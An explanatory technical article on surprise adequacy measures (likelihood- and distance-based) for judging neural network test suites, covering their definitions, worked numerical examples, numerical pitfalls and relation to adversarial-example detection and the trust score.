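# Surprise adequacy and activation-distribution measures of neural network test suites

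## Test adequacy and the case for measuring surprise

Surprise adequacy is a family of scores for testing neural networks. Each score measures how much the activations that a test input produces in part of a network differ from those the training data produced there. Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced the idea in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) because they wanted something better than the coverage measures that researchers had just adapted from ordinary software testing. "Surprise" here means statistical rarity or distance, and implies nothing about what a network experiences.

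### Adequacy in ordinary software

A test case is an input together with a way of deciding whether the program passed. A test suite is a set of test cases. Testers cannot try every input, so they need a rule for how much testing is enough, called a test adequacy criterion. Statement coverage requires the suite to execute every statement in the program. Branch coverage requires it to take every branch, including both the true and the false side of each "if".

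A test adequacy criterion grades a set of tests and can take two forms (Zhu, Hall and May, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, 1997). As a stopping rule, it takes a program, a specification and a test set and returns true or false. As a measurement, it takes the same inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1. For example, a suite that executes 85 of 100 statements has a statement coverage of 0.85. Setting a minimum value turns the measurement into a stopping rule.

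A test suite can be adequate by a coverage criterion and still miss a fault. The textbook chapter *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (Pezzè and Young, 2007) gives the example of a short Java method that collapses runs of spaces in a string. A single input without spaces executes every statement. Branch coverage also requires a space that the method drops, but one test case can still achieve it. The method breaks on an empty string because it reads the first character without checking that there is one, and neither criterion exposes this fault. Coverage still has some value, because a suite that never runs a faulty statement cannot reveal the fault in it.

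### Layers, activations and traces

Statement coverage is useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. An image classifier's code performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, and only the numbers change. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tried, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code.

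A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. A training procedure sets the weights using a training set, which for a classifier consists of examples labelled with their correct class. MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, has 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing.

A network consists of layers, and each layer of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation: it adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, and it feeds the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. At the end of a classifier there is usually a softmax, a formula that turns the final scores $z_1,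 z_2, \ldots$ into class probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network converts final scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and predicts the first class. A tester can calculate uncertainty from these probabilities, for example as one minus the highest. This takes very little computation, so surprise scores need to offer some advantage over it.

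Surprise scores are based on a network's internal activations. Kim and colleagues define the activation trace of an input $x$ over a chosen set of neurons $N$ as the vector $\alpha_N(x)$ of the activations that $x$ produces in those neurons. If a hidden layer has three neurons and an image produces activations of 0.2, 1.4 and 0, its trace in that layer is (0.2, 1.4, 0). A second image with the trace (0.3, 1.3, 0) is close to the first, and a third with (2.9, 0, 4.1) is far from both. The network already computes these values when it makes a prediction, so a tester only has to store them. Running the whole training set $T$ through the network and keeping every trace gives the collection $A_N(T)$. All the surprise scores compare a new trace either with this whole collection or with the part that belongs to the class the network predicts. The class-specific comparison can identify an input that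 is unusual for a "7" but not unusual among digits in general.

### Neuron coverage and two complaints

Before surprise adequacy, the leading way to put activations to work in testing was neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed as a counterpart to code coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one input of the suite drives above a threshold:

$$NC(X) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \alpha_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|N|}$$

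The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for some", but the paper's text and algorithm count a neuron as soon as any input activates it. *DeepXplore* gives a small example in which a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so the coverage is 0.625. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) refined the count in *DeepGauge*. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation over the training data, divided that range into $k$ equal sections, and measured the share of all neurons' sections that a test suite reaches. They called this k-multisection neuron coverage, and added criteria for activations outside the training range.

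Kim and colleagues had two complaints about this approach. One was that counting threshold crossings discards information about how far an activation went past the threshold. Suppose a neuron's activation stayed between 0 and 10 throughout training, and one test input drives it to 11 and another to 300. Every criterion that only counts crossings treats the two inputs alike, although the second drives the neuron much further outside its training range.

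They also complained that the counts give little information about a single input. An input gives each neuron exactly one activation, so it can reach at most one of the $k$ sections per neuron, and its k-multisection coverage is at most $1/k$. With $k$ at 1,000, every input that keeps all neurons within their training ranges scores exactly 0.001, whether it is a typical digit or one that is hard for the network to classify. Plain neuron coverage varies from input to input, but it is unclear why an image that activates more neurons should be a better test.

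The loss of distance is a defect if degree matters. The objection about single inputs is different, since the definitions that Zhu and colleagues give never required a criterion to rank individual tests. It matters in practice because labelling takes a lot of work, and somebody with thousands of unlabelled images wants to know which hundred to look at first. A later paper, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), adds the deeper objection that nobody knows what role an individual neuron plays in a network of practical size, so nobody can explain what a suite gains by covering one more of them. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), raises a related doubt about coverage, citing initial experiments on unaltered inputs that found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number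 of its inputs that the network misclassified.

### Kinds of test input

Experiments on surprise use several sorts of unusual input, and results for one sort often fail to carry over to another.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network err. An attacker might alter the grey levels of a handwritten 4 so faintly that a person sees no difference, while the network now outputs 9. A corrupted input has realistic damage that wasn't designed to fool the network, such as noise, blur or typing errors. An out-of-focus photograph of the same 4 is a corrupted input. An out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of a shoe given to the digit classifier, comes from a different distribution than the training data.

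These categories are not sharply separated. Pei and colleagues show a road scene in which a driving network correctly turned left, and a slightly darker version in which it turned right and hit the guard rail. Darkening is a realistic change, but their program found it by following the network's own gradients, much as an attack does. The idea of a misclassified input works well enough for the blurred 4 but hardly applies to an out-of-distribution input like the shoe, which has no correct digit.

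### ROC-AUC and APFD

The experiments use two summary figures throughout. One is ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two adversarial images have surprise scores of 3 and 5 and two ordinary images have scores of 1 and 4, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a value well below that means the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Kim and colleagues chose ROC-AUC because it accounts for both true and false positives, and they report it as a percentage.

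APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, measures how early an ordering of tests reaches the failing ones. For $n$ tests and $m$ faults, where the first test to reveal fault $i$ stands at position $p_i$,

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{p_1 + \cdots + p_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

For classifiers, each misclassified input usually counts as one fault. If two of ten inputs fail, an ordering that puts them first has an APFD of 90%, the highest possible in this case, and an ordering that puts them last has an APFD of 10%. Random orderings average 50%. With $m$ failing inputs out of $n$, the maximum is $1 - m/2n$, which falls to 75% when half of the inputs fail, so APFD figures from test sets with very different error rates are not directly comparable.

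### The argument for surprise

The case that Kim and colleagues made in 2018 comes down to four premises.

1. The activation trace of an input captures what the network does with that input.
2. A network errs more often on inputs whose traces are unlike those of its training data.
3. A suite whose inputs range from familiar to unfamiliar tests a network better than a suite without that spread.
4. Beyond some level of surprise, an input stops being relevant to the network's task.

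The paper assumes its claim about traces. The claim is hard to dispute for traces over all neurons, because in a plain feed-forward network the activations of any one layer determine everything that later layers compute. But the scores depend on a stronger assumption, that a single number computed from the trace of a chosen layer still separates inputs that the network handles differently. One check is to compute the same score from another layer, or from a second network trained on the same data with different random starting weights. If the ranking of the inputs changes a lot, the score depends as much on the choice of layer or starting weights as on the inputs.

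Whether unfamiliar traces are associated with errors is the easiest of the four to test. A researcher sorts test inputs by surprise, checks whether the misclassified ones tend to have high scores, and summarizes the result with ROC-AUC or APFD. The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Attackers select adversarial examples because they make the network fail, so a score that separates them from ordinary images may only be detecting a side effect of the attack. It could still miss the ordinary images that the network gets wrong.

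To test the value of spread, one would compare suites of equal size that differ in their range of surprise, and count the distinct faults that each reveals. Adding adversarial examples to a suite is not enough, because that can widen the range and raise the number of failures at the same time. Kim and colleagues base their case for spread partly on earlier work in ordinary software testing, where diverse test sets had shown benefits. That case is in some tension with the premise that errors gather among the most surprising inputs. If they do, a tester looking for failures should choose those inputs and skip the familiar ones. Spreading the suite helps only if failures at different levels of surprise have different causes, or if it is worth confirming that the network handles familiar inputs. Pei and colleagues raise a similar concern in *DeepXplore*, warning that a search for disagreements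 between networks that ignores coverage might keep finding the same root cause in different forms.

The 2018 paper's example of an irrelevant input is a picture of a traffic sign used to test a classifier for animal photographs. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester has to set an upper bound. Evidence for any particular bound would have to come from people judging whether high-scoring inputs still belong to the task.

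Rare but legitimate inputs make it hard to exclude irrelevant ones with an upper bound on surprise. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars and mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. They argue that regular testing would never reveal the error because an image is so unlikely to contain a red nose. Both the clown and the traffic sign could produce unfamiliar traces, although only the clown belongs to the task. An upper bound helps only if irrelevant inputs score higher than rare relevant ones, which none of the premises guarantees.

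### Two meanings of "adequacy"

In ordinary testing, adequacy is a property of a suite. The literature on surprise also applies the word to single inputs. Kim and colleagues (2023) use an input's adequacy to mean the degree to which it lies out of distribution. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) first treats surprise adequacy as what a set of inputs achieves by showing varying degrees of surprise, and then as a numeric score for one input. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) list both uses: assessing the strength of test suites, and finding inputs that the training data did not represent well enough.

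Surprise adequacy (SA) is the score of a single input, while surprise coverage is the share of intervals on the surprise scale that a suite's inputs reach. A high SA does not by itself make an input a good test, since the traffic sign may well have one. A suite of a hundred inputs with nearly the same very high SA has almost no surprise coverage. An experiment in which SA picks out misclassified inputs supports using SA to decide which inputs to label first, but it does not show whether a suite with higher surprise coverage finds more faults.

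## Likelihood-based surprise adequacy

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how rare an input's activation trace is compared with the traces of the training data. The score is low if many training inputs produced nearly the same activations, and high if none came close. Calculating it requires a density that has a value everywhere, including where no training trace lies. Kim and colleagues derive this density from the finite set of training traces using kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method.

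### Kernel density estimation

A density describes how closely packed values are. The familiar way to estimate one is a histogram, which divides the range of a neuron's activations into bins, counts the training values in each bin, and scales the bars so that their total area is one. The estimate depends on where the bins begin, and two almost equal activations on either side of a bin edge can get very different estimates.

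Kernel density estimation does without bins. The tester centres a smooth bump, the kernel, on every training value, and the estimate at any point is the average height of all the bumps there. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel of width $h$, the estimate at activation $a$ from training activations $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ is

$$\hat{f}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(a-a_i)^2/2h^2}$$

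The width, or bandwidth, strongly affects the estimate. If it is too small, the estimate has a spike at each training value and gaps in between, so an ordinary new value can look rare. If it is too large, the bumps blur together and hide real gaps.

A trace contains many activations, so the bump has to extend in many dimensions. For a new input $x$ and the training set $T$, Kim and colleagues define

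$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|A_N(T)|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K_H\big(\alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_i)\big), \qquad LSA(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

where $K_H$ is a Gaussian kernel and the bandwidth matrix $H$ sets its width in every direction. The minus sign makes rare inputs score high. The definition is still current, although names vary: *FuzzInsight* (2026) gives the same two steps but calls the score of a single input likelihood-based surprise *coverage*.

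Suppose that the chosen layer has one neuron, that its training activations were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and that the kernel has a width of 0.2. The calculation for two new inputs, one with an activation of 1.2 and one with 2.4, looks like this:

| | New input at 1.2 | New input at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the bump centred on 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.00000000005 |
| Height of the bump centred on 1.2 | 1.99 | 0.00000003 |
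| Height of the bump centred on 1.4 | 1.21 | 0.0000074 |
| Density (average of the three) | 1.47 | 0.0000025 |
| LSA | −0.39 | 12.9 |

The first LSA is negative because the density there is greater than 1. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and it does when values are concentrated in a region much smaller than one unit. LSA therefore has no natural zero. Multiplying every activation and the kernel width by ten would change the two scores to 1.9 and 15.2, making the first positive but leaving their order and the gap between them unchanged. In a layer of 128 neurons, the same rescaling would add about 295 to every score.

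The range of LSA values also varies between real networks, so in 2023 Kim and colleagues had to set a range for each network they studied. They chose −200 to 400 for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and −70 to 0 for Chauffeur, a network that predicts steering angles. An LSA of 50 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which network and layer it came from.

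### From layer to score

The tester first chooses a layer, and this choice can change the results considerably. Kim and colleagues tried using every neuron in the network instead, but found it infeasible "due to precision loss".

A filter then drops neurons whose activation variance over the training data is below a threshold, $10^{-5}$ by default. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier that Kim and colleagues used in 2023, this default left 120 of 128 neurons. A threshold of $10^{-3}$ left 70, and $10^{-2}$ left four.

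Kim and colleagues justify the filter by saying that low-variance neurons add little information to the density estimate. That is true for telling training inputs apart, but it seems doubtful for spotting new ones. If a neuron stayed at zero for all 50,000 training images and a test image drives it to 5, that is a very clear sign of novelty, and the filter removes it. The better reason for the filter is that the density calculation fails when a neuron never varies.

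For classifiers, the tester groups the training traces by predicted class, estimates a separate density for each group, and scores each new input against the density for its predicted class. A steering network has no classes, so the tester estimates one density from all its training traces.

Fitting a separate density to each class makes scores hard to compare across classes. If the traces of one class spread twice as widely as those of another in each of 128 neurons, its typical members will have an LSA about 89 higher. In a ranking of all test inputs by LSA, an ordinary member of the first class can therefore appear above a clearly unusual member of the second.

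Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth by Scott's rule, which multiplies the spread of the training traces by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of traces and $d$ the number of neurons. The three activations in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the factor is 0.80, so the bandwidth is 0.16. The input at 1.2 then scores −0.46, close to its earlier score, while the score of the input at 2.4 rises from 12.9 to 19.6. The bandwidth most affects the scores of inputs furthest from the training traces, which are usually the ones that interest a tester most.

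### Origin in the detection of adversarial examples

Kim and colleagues present LSA as an extension of a method for detecting attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that natural images occupy a small, connected region of the space of possible images, and that an attack pushes an image out of this region. They expected the regions of different classes to have simpler shapes in the last hidden layer than among raw pixels, so they estimated densities there. If the network predicted class $t$, they calculated the density of the new image's trace among the traces of training images labelled $t$, and flagged the image when the negative logarithm of that density was too high.

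To test this, they attacked images that their networks had classified correctly. The attacked image had a lower density than the original in 90.5% to 98.5% of cases on MNIST and 70.1% to 98.8% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. On MNIST, the attacked images also had lower densities than images with random noise of matching size in at least 86.7% of cases, so altering pixels was not enough to explain the drop.

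Feinman and colleagues combined density with uncertainty, which they measured as the variation in the network's output over 50 runs with randomly chosen neurons switched off. One of their attacks keeps altering an image well after the network has started to misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of the resulting images had higher uncertainty than the originals, but 98.8% had lower density. A detector that used both measures reached a ROC-AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, with both clean and noisy images as the negative cases.

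LSA is therefore nearly the same as the quantity that Feinman and colleagues had thresholded a year earlier. Kim and colleagues mainly changed how it is used, keeping the whole scale instead of reducing it to a yes or no for each image, so that a tester could rank inputs or look for a suite that covers many levels of surprise. They also allowed any layer, added the variance filter, and grouped training inputs by predicted class instead of by label, as Feinman and colleagues had done.

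The change of bandwidth also introduced numerical problems. Feinman and colleagues tuned a single width and applied it equally in all directions. Scott's rule, as implemented in the LSA software, instead takes the shape of the kernel from the covariance matrix of the traces, which holds the variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. The problems arise from inverting this matrix, which the kernel formula requires.

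### What happens in a large layer

Density estimation works well for one neuron but badly for a hundred. Kim and colleagues trained on 50,000 MNIST images, about 5,000 per digit. For a class with 5,000 training traces, the factor in Scott's rule is 0.18 for one neuron, so the kernel centred on each trace is less than a fifth as wide as the data. For 128 neurons the factor is 0.94, so each kernel is almost as wide as the whole class in every direction, too wide to reveal any gap or cluster inside it.

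Distances between traces also become more alike. Suppose for simplicity that the activations are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two traces is a sum of 128 squared differences, and with so many terms the large and small ones mostly average out. The average training trace lies about 16 units from a typical input, and nearly all of them lie between 14 and 18 units away.

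The kernel then magnifies the small remaining differences in distance, because its height falls exponentially with the squared distance. In this example, a training trace 15.1 units away counts about eight million times as much as one 16 units away. The nearest few traces, often just one, dominate the sum over 5,000 traces, so LSA becomes little more than the squared distance to the nearest training trace plus a constant. Activations in a real network are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the exact numbers will differ, but the effect is general.

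For the same reason, a single odd training input can have a large influence. In the one-neuron example, an input with an activation of 5.0 scores 162.4. If one stray training activation of 5.0 joins the other three and the width stays at 0.2, the score falls to 0.7. One mislabelled or corrupted training image could similarly lower the score of every test input that resembles it. The example suggests that outliers should be removed from the training data, although Weiss and colleagues argue that LSA does not need this because outliers have low density by definition.

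### Crashes and repairs

The covariance matrix can't be inverted if some neuron, or some combination of neurons, never varies, and the inverse is unreliable if the variation is tiny. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.999999, the difference between them has a variance of only 0.000002. A new input that puts this difference just 0.01 from its mean is then about seven standard deviations out. A small rounding error could have the same effect. The variance filter doesn't prevent this, because each neuron varies enough to pass it.

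Having too few traces also makes the matrix singular, so it has no inverse. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tried to save time by estimating densities from a random part of the training set. With 10% of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they got no valid LSA scores, though 30% worked. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 10% leaves about 50 traces per class. The layer had 64 neurons, and 50 traces can't vary in 64 independent directions, so the failure was to be expected. Using 10% of ImageNet, or about 128 images for each of its 1,000 classes, also failed.

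Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, encountered such crashes while comparing many ways of ordering test inputs. As far as they knew, all public code for surprise adequacy papers used the same density routine, which they credit to scikit-learn, although their footnote links to SciPy's version. They blamed the crashes on an imprecise covariance matrix and thought that earlier authors had avoided them by choosing layers with few neurons and dropping low-variance neurons.

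Their own implementation has three safeguards. The tester can limit the estimate to a fixed number of neurons, chosen by highest variance. The program also adds a small number to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, as if every neuron had a little independent noise added. If the estimate still fails, which they say is very rare, the program returns a surprise of 0.

The added number prevents the crash but also changes the scores. With the two correlated neurons above, adding 0.01 to each variance would reduce the deviation from seven standard deviations to 0.07. Weiss and Tonella keep the number small to limit this distortion. Returning 0 is more questionable, because LSA has no natural zero. It is the highest possible surprise on the range that Kim and colleagues set for Chauffeur, but the lowest on the range they set for a classifier of house numbers. All inputs in a class also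 share a covariance matrix, so one failure would give them all the same score.

The densities can also be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Kim and colleagues allowed LSA values up to 2,000 for MNIST, which corresponds to a density of about $10^{-869}$. The smallest number that a computer normally stores at full precision is around $10^{-308}$. Software has to work with logarithms throughout, or the density rounds to zero and the score becomes infinite.

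Even when the calculation succeeds, LSA is slow, because each new trace must be compared with every stored training trace in its group. The full calculation for ImageNet took Kim and colleagues about four and a half hours, although running the training images through the network took two thirds of that time. The tester must also have the training data, which *DANDI Diffusion as Normative Distribution for Deep Neural Network Input* (2025) describes as the major weakness of surprise adequacy in general. The *Surprise Adequacy* documentation for dnn-tip, Weiss and Tonella's software, suggests that users may be better off with the Mahalanobis variant, which replaces the kernel density estimate with a single Gaussian. *ADEPT* (2026), a framework that runs many test adequacy measures through one interface, still includes LSA.

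### Errors that are not surprising

*MetaSel* (2025) restates for LSA the premise that networks make errors more often on unfamiliar inputs. This premise can be true on average and still not account for an important kind of error.

Suppose the three training activations in the example, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, came from images of the digit 9, and images of the digit 4 produced 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. A handwritten 4 with a nearly closed top produces an activation of 1.2, and the network wrongly predicts 9. LSA compares the activation with those of the 9s and gives −0.39, the lowest score in the example. If LSA had compared it with those of the 4s, the score would have been 40.9.

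Comparing the image with the 4s would have exposed the error, but the tester would have to know that it shows a 4, and anyone who knows that can see the mistake without a score. For unlabelled inputs, only the predicted class is available, and it tends to be the class that gives the lowest surprise. The network makes its prediction from the last hidden layer's trace alone, so an input usually gets the label 9 because its trace in that layer resembles those of other 9s. If a badly written 4 and a real 9 have the same trace there, they get the same prediction and the same LSA, and no other score computed from that trace and the prediction could separate them.

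Feinman and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem, warning that density may not work well when an attacked image lands very near the region of the wrong class. They added the uncertainty measure partly to cover such cases. When they followed an attack step by step on a few MNIST images, the density fell for the original class and rose for the wrong one. If an attack continues this way, the image looks more and more normal for the class the network predicts. In their experiments, most attacked images did not reach that point and still had lower densities than the originals.

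Kim and colleagues applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to an MNIST classifier and found that, in the last hidden layer, the attacked images were less surprising by LSA than ordinary test images. The ROC-AUC was 37.96% in that layer, but more than 99% in earlier layers. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite for this attack in the last hidden layer of their MNIST network, where 98.4% of the attacked images had a lower density than the originals. The two groups used different networks and bandwidths, and the 2023 paper reports figures above and below 50% for that layer depending on the variance filter, so neither result shows how common the problem is.

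Grouping by predicted class also affects how LSA scores mistakes that the network already makes on its training set. If the network misclassifies some training 4s as 9s, their traces become part of the "9" group, and a similar 4 in the test set then counts as a familiar 9. Feinman and colleagues' grouping by label keeps those traces out of the "9" group. The difference is negligible for a network that gets nearly all its training images right, but if it gets many wrong, LSA will tend to give low scores to the errors that the network makes most consistently.

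## Distance-based surprise adequacy

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares two distances: the distance from a new input's trace to the nearest training trace of its predicted class, and the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in another class. It needs no density estimate. Because it doesn't invert a covariance matrix, it avoids the crashes that affect LSA, and Kim and colleagues could run it on all the neurons of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at once.

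### The two steps

Suppose the network predicts class $c$ for a new input $x$. Among the training inputs that the network also assigns to $c$, the tester finds the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x$. This is the reference point, $x_a$. The tester then searches from $x_a$, not from $x$, for the nearest trace of any other class, $x_b$. DSA is the ratio of the two distances:

$$dist_a = \|\alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_a)\|, \qquad dist_b = \|\alpha_N(x_a) - \alpha_N(x_b)\|, \qquad DSA(x) = \frac{dist_a}{dist_b}$$

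The double bars stand for straight-line (Euclidean) distance. As in LSA, a training input belongs to the class the network predicts for it, whatever its label.

A score of 0 means the new trace is identical to a training trace of the predicted class. A score of 1 means the input is as far from its reference point as the reference point is from the nearest other class. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the score unchanged, so DSA values vary less between networks than LSA values do. In 2023, Kim and colleagues measured surprise coverage on four image classifiers, using upper bounds of 2.0 to 3.2 for DSA and 400 to 3,200 for LSA. But the division doesn't adjust for the spread of a class. If the traces of one class lie far apart, its ordinary members tend to have a larger $dist_a$ and so a higher score.

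DSA applies only to classifiers, because a network that predicts steering angles has no other class from which to take $x_b$. Kim and colleagues also restrict it to classifiers because, without class boundaries, a trace that is far from some training trace may still lie in a crowded region. This objection does not apply to the distance to the nearest training trace, since a region is hardly crowded if even the nearest trace is far away. The distance $dist_a$ could therefore serve as a surprise score for a steering network, with all the training traces treated as one group.

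### Closeness to a class boundary

Take a layer with a single neuron whose activation can be negative. Class A has training traces at 0 and 1, and class B has traces at 4 and 5. The network predicts A for two new inputs, whose traces are at 2.4 and −2.

| | New input at 2.4 | New input at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest trace of class A | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to it ($dist_a$) | 1.4 | 2 |
| Nearest trace of class B, measured from there | 4 | 4 |
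| Distance between those two traces ($dist_b$) | 3 | 4 |
| DSA | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Kim and colleagues argue that DSA indicates how close an input is to a class boundary, and that inputs near a boundary are more surprising and more valuable as tests. They repeated the argument unchanged in 2023, and *MetaSel* also describes DSA as prioritizing inputs near decision boundaries.

The example shows that this isn't true in general. The input at −2 scores higher than the input at 2.4, even though 2.4 is almost halfway between the two classes and −2 is on the far side of class A, 6 units from the nearest B. An input at −10 would score 2.5. If the network switches from A to B at the midpoint, 2.5, no input in the gap between the classes can score more than 0.5, so the highest scores in this example all belong to inputs outside the gap.

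The claim is partly true for inputs that are equally far from their own class. An input at −1.4 is as far from class A as the one at 2.4, but it scores only 0.35 because its reference point is further from class B. Closeness to the other class raises the score only through $dist_b$, which is measured from the reference point rather than the input. Kim and colleagues also describe DSA, more accurately, as comparing the distance from an input to its own class with the known distance between that class and the others.

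*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) treats inputs near a boundary and inputs in sparse regions as separate cases, both worth testing. DSA can find either kind, but its value doesn't show which. The difference matters to a tester. In digit recognition, for example, an input near a boundary may be a digit that is hard to tell from another, while one far from all the training data may not be a digit at all. A tester who is interested in closeness to the boundary can measure it more directly. In the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, the distance to the boundary between two classes can be calculated from the final layer's weights, without training traces. *ADEPT* offers both DSA and a criterion based on extracting the decision boundary.

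### Stray training traces

Each DSA score depends on only two training traces, so one unusual trace can change it considerably. Suppose class A also contains an isolated trace at −4, perhaps from a badly scanned image. An input at −3 previously scored 3/4, or 0.75. Its reference point is now the trace at −4, which is 1 unit from the input and 8 units from class B, so its score falls to 0.13. Other class A inputs near −4 also score low.

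A stray trace in another class has the opposite effect. For example, a fifth trace at 2.6 could join the original four if someone labelled an image of class A as B and the network learned the wrong label. For the input at 2.4, $dist_b$ would then shrink from 3 to 1.6 and the score would rise from 0.47 to 0.88. For the input at −2, $dist_b$ would shrink from 4 to 2.6 and the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.77, even though the stray trace is 4.6 units away from that input. The input at 2.4, which had the lower score, would now have the higher one.

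The score can jump between two nearly identical inputs even if the training data stay the same. With the isolated trace at −4 in place, an input at −2.1 uses that trace as its reference point and scores 0.24. An input at −1.9 is nearer to the trace at 0, so it uses that one instead and scores 0.48, twice as much.

### Cost and the choice of training traces

DSA's two searches together cover the whole training set. For an MNIST test image, the first search goes through the traces of the predicted class, about 6,000 of the 60,000 training traces, and the second goes through the other 54,000. Scoring the 10,000 test images takes about 600 million distance calculations, each between vectors with one entry per neuron in the layer. A program could avoid much of this work by calculating $dist_b$ in advance for every training trace, since $dist_b$ depends on the new input only through the choice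 of reference point. For a large training set, that preparation would also take a lot of computation.

Weiss and colleagues timed DSA on the MNIST test set. The original software took 4 minutes 44 seconds on a laptop and 2 minutes 12 seconds on a desktop computer. Their own version, which processes inputs in batches and in parallel, took 13 seconds on the laptop and 4 on the desktop. With their code, LSA took 4 seconds on the laptop and 12 on the desktop, so which score is faster depends on the machine.

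Faster code doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so Weiss and colleagues also tried comparing new inputs with only part of the training set. They expected each additional training trace to improve the scores less than the one before and proposed three ways of choosing which traces to keep.

Uniform sampling picks traces at random, which on average preserves their distribution, including any noise. If a tester keeps a third of the traces, a noisy trace has a one in three chance of remaining.

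Unsurprising-first sampling is meant to remove the noise. For each predicted class, the program calculates the LSA of every training trace and keeps the required share with the lowest values. It would first remove the isolated trace at −4 from class A and the mislabelled one at 2.6 from class B, because each is the furthest from the rest of its group. However, the method can't separate noise from rare but correct examples. If the training set contains a few correctly labelled sevens with a crossbar, the program may discard them, and a similar seven in the test set then gets a higher surprise value than it should.

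Using LSA for this selection may also give isolated and typical training traces almost the same score, unless the program leaves each trace out of its own density estimate. Each trace is at the centre of its own kernel, and in a large layer that kernel can contribute more to the trace's estimated density than all the others combined.

Neighbour-free sampling drops one of any two traces of the same predicted class that are less than a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ apart. This thins out crowded regions but keeps isolated traces, including stray ones. Weiss and colleagues point out that dropping one of the pair increases the distance from any other input to its nearest trace by at most $\varepsilon$, and conclude that DSA changes only slightly. That usually holds, but if an input is about equally far from two traces, its reference point can change and its score can jump, as happens with the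 inputs near −2. The tester also has to find by trial and error the $\varepsilon$ that leaves the desired number of traces. In the worst case, the selection time grows with the square of the training set's size, but the program has to make the selection only once per trained network.

Weiss and colleagues consider only uniform sampling suitable for LSA, partly because thinning out crowded regions would distort the densities that LSA estimates. On MNIST, keeping a third of the traces reduced DSA's detection of adversarial examples by less than 2% with all three sampling strategies.

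Vekariya and colleagues reduce both computation time and the influence of stray traces by measuring an input's distance from the centre of a class, defined as the mean of the class's training traces. One stray trace among 5,000 hardly moves the mean, and their calculation was on average 36 times faster than DSA. They argue that their measure also separates correct from incorrect predictions better than DSA, and illustrate this with two inputs of the same class, one classified correctly and one not, that have nearly equal DSA ratios. But they measure each input's distance from the centre of its true class, which requires a label, whereas DSA uses only the predicted class. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well either approach would find errors among unlabelled inputs.

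### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a ratio that is easily confused with DSA. Their trust score measures both distances from the new input. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $H_c$ the set of training points labelled $c$ after a filter has removed outliers, and $d(x, H_c)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest point in that set, then

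$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat{y}} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat{y}})}$$

A high value means the input is much closer to its predicted class than to any other. A value below 1 means another class is closer, so the prediction may be wrong.

The filter serves the same purpose as unsurprising-first sampling. It measures the distance from each training point to its tenth nearest neighbour in the same class and discards the points with the largest distances. Cross-validation (trying different values on held-out parts of the training data) determines what share of points to discard.

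The trust score also groups training points by label, as Feinman and colleagues did, whereas DSA groups them by the network's prediction. The trust score can therefore be low for a mistake that the network also makes on its training data. DSA and LSA tend to rate such mistakes as unsurprising.

A third formula appears in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code. It gives DSA as the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class divided by the distance to the nearest example of a different class, plus a tiny number to prevent division by zero. As written, both distances start from the new input, so this is roughly the trust score turned upside down, without the filter. Applied to the two classes on the line, the formulas give:

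| Input, predicted A | DSA (2018 definition) | Trust score, no filter | DSA as written in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 16 | 0.06 |
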